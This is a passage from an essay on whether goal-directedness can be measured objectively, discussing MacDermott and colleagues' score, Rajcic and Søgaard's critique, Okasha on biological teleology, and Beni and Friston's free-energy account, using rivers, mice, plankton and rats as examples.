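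The size of the target also affects the score. MacDermott and colleagues simulated a traveller on a windy grid beside a cliff. A perfect traveller scored 37.8 when its target was a single square, but only 16.8 when the target was three squares wide, because more ways of moving would have reached it. The sea is a very wide target for a river. On an island without closed basins, every branch leads to the sea, so the river scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that any system scores zero for an outcome its choices can't affect.

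The score also depends on which outcomes the observer measures. If the outcome is the system's own movement, any perfectly regular behaviour can get the highest score, including that of a river that always turns left. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving a system's own actions out of its possible goals. But an observer who never thinks of the real goal may get a score that is too low, so MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence rather than proof that a goal is present or absent.

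### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so moving at random is as good as any plan. Similarly, the river on the island reaches the sea whichever way it flows. In another example there is no cheese at all, and every path serves the goal equally well. They grant that the score is then zero, but point out that no mouse could score higher, so the score can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. This is a fair criticism, and the example of the cat at the empty mousehole supports it too.

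They also raise the problem of too many goals, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. They conclude that a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but it doesn't make the result arbitrary. Once an observer has chosen the variables and the rival explanations, it is a fact that the slope predicts the river's course better than the sea does. People can dispute the observer's choices and give reasons for them.

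They discuss another proposal, by Everitt and colleagues, which they think could help with odd cases such as a stone that supposedly craves cheese. The proposal first measures what an agent can do and then how fully it uses that ability toward a task. It isn't obvious that this would help with the stone, which can only lie still and does that perfectly. The measure would also have to require that the system could have done something else.

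Okasha sets out three views of statements about goals in biology. Such statements may report objective facts, express a human bias that science should get rid of, or be useful without being literally true. Some cases favour the third view. For example, biologists explain why a female rat kills malformed offspring by saying that she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This helps explain the behaviour even if no such thought occurs to the rat.

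In other cases, the goal looks more like a matter of objective fact. Freshwater plankton move up and down each day, and Larry Wright noted that experiments with artificial light could show what they are following. He thought their goal was a steady level of light and the behaviour's function was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators. Either way, an experimenter can change the light without changing the benefit and see which one the plankton follow.

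The old saying "water seeks its own level" is a useful fiction. A plumber can use it to predict where a flooded pipe will overflow, and it may help someone who has never studied pressure more than any physical theory would. If usefulness to a particular observer were enough, water would have a goal for that person until they learned the physics. Dennett's view therefore needs a standard that doesn't depend on what one observer happens to know.

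### How far ahead a system looks

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, look for an objective standard in the systems themselves. They start from the free energy principle, which describes self-organising systems as if each had a model of the world and acted to keep its model and its surroundings in agreement. *Free energy* is an upper limit on how surprising the system's sensory inputs can be under its model. Some systems reduce it only from moment to moment. Others have models with *temporal depth*, which cover the future consequences of different possible actions.

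On this view, only a system of the second kind can have goals in the fullest sense. A goal is a future state that the system intends, whether or not it comes about, so the mouse can be the cat's goal even if it never appears. Beni and Friston say that people can have goals "but the weather cannot". They allow that simpler systems, even some that merely follow a path of least action, may be goal-directed in a more basic sense. A river presumably belongs with the weather, because its next movement depends on its present state and not on any comparison of possible futures. The thermostat and the bacterium would also rank low. The bacterium has a memory of a few seconds, but nothing in its known machinery compares what would happen if it swam one way or the other.

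The difficulty is deciding when a model belongs to the system. Beni and Friston accept that even evolution, which plans nothing, can be described as reducing free energy, so the description alone can't show that a system contains a model. The same problem arose for the thermostat's dial, which might represent a temperature only to the people who read it.

Changing the consequences of an action can test, at least in animals, whether the action depends on its expected outcome. In experiments in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When the lever came back, the rats pressed it less, although pressing had never led to illness. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. Rats with much longer training kept pressing,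 apparently out of habit, so the same action can depend on its expected outcome in one rat but not in another.
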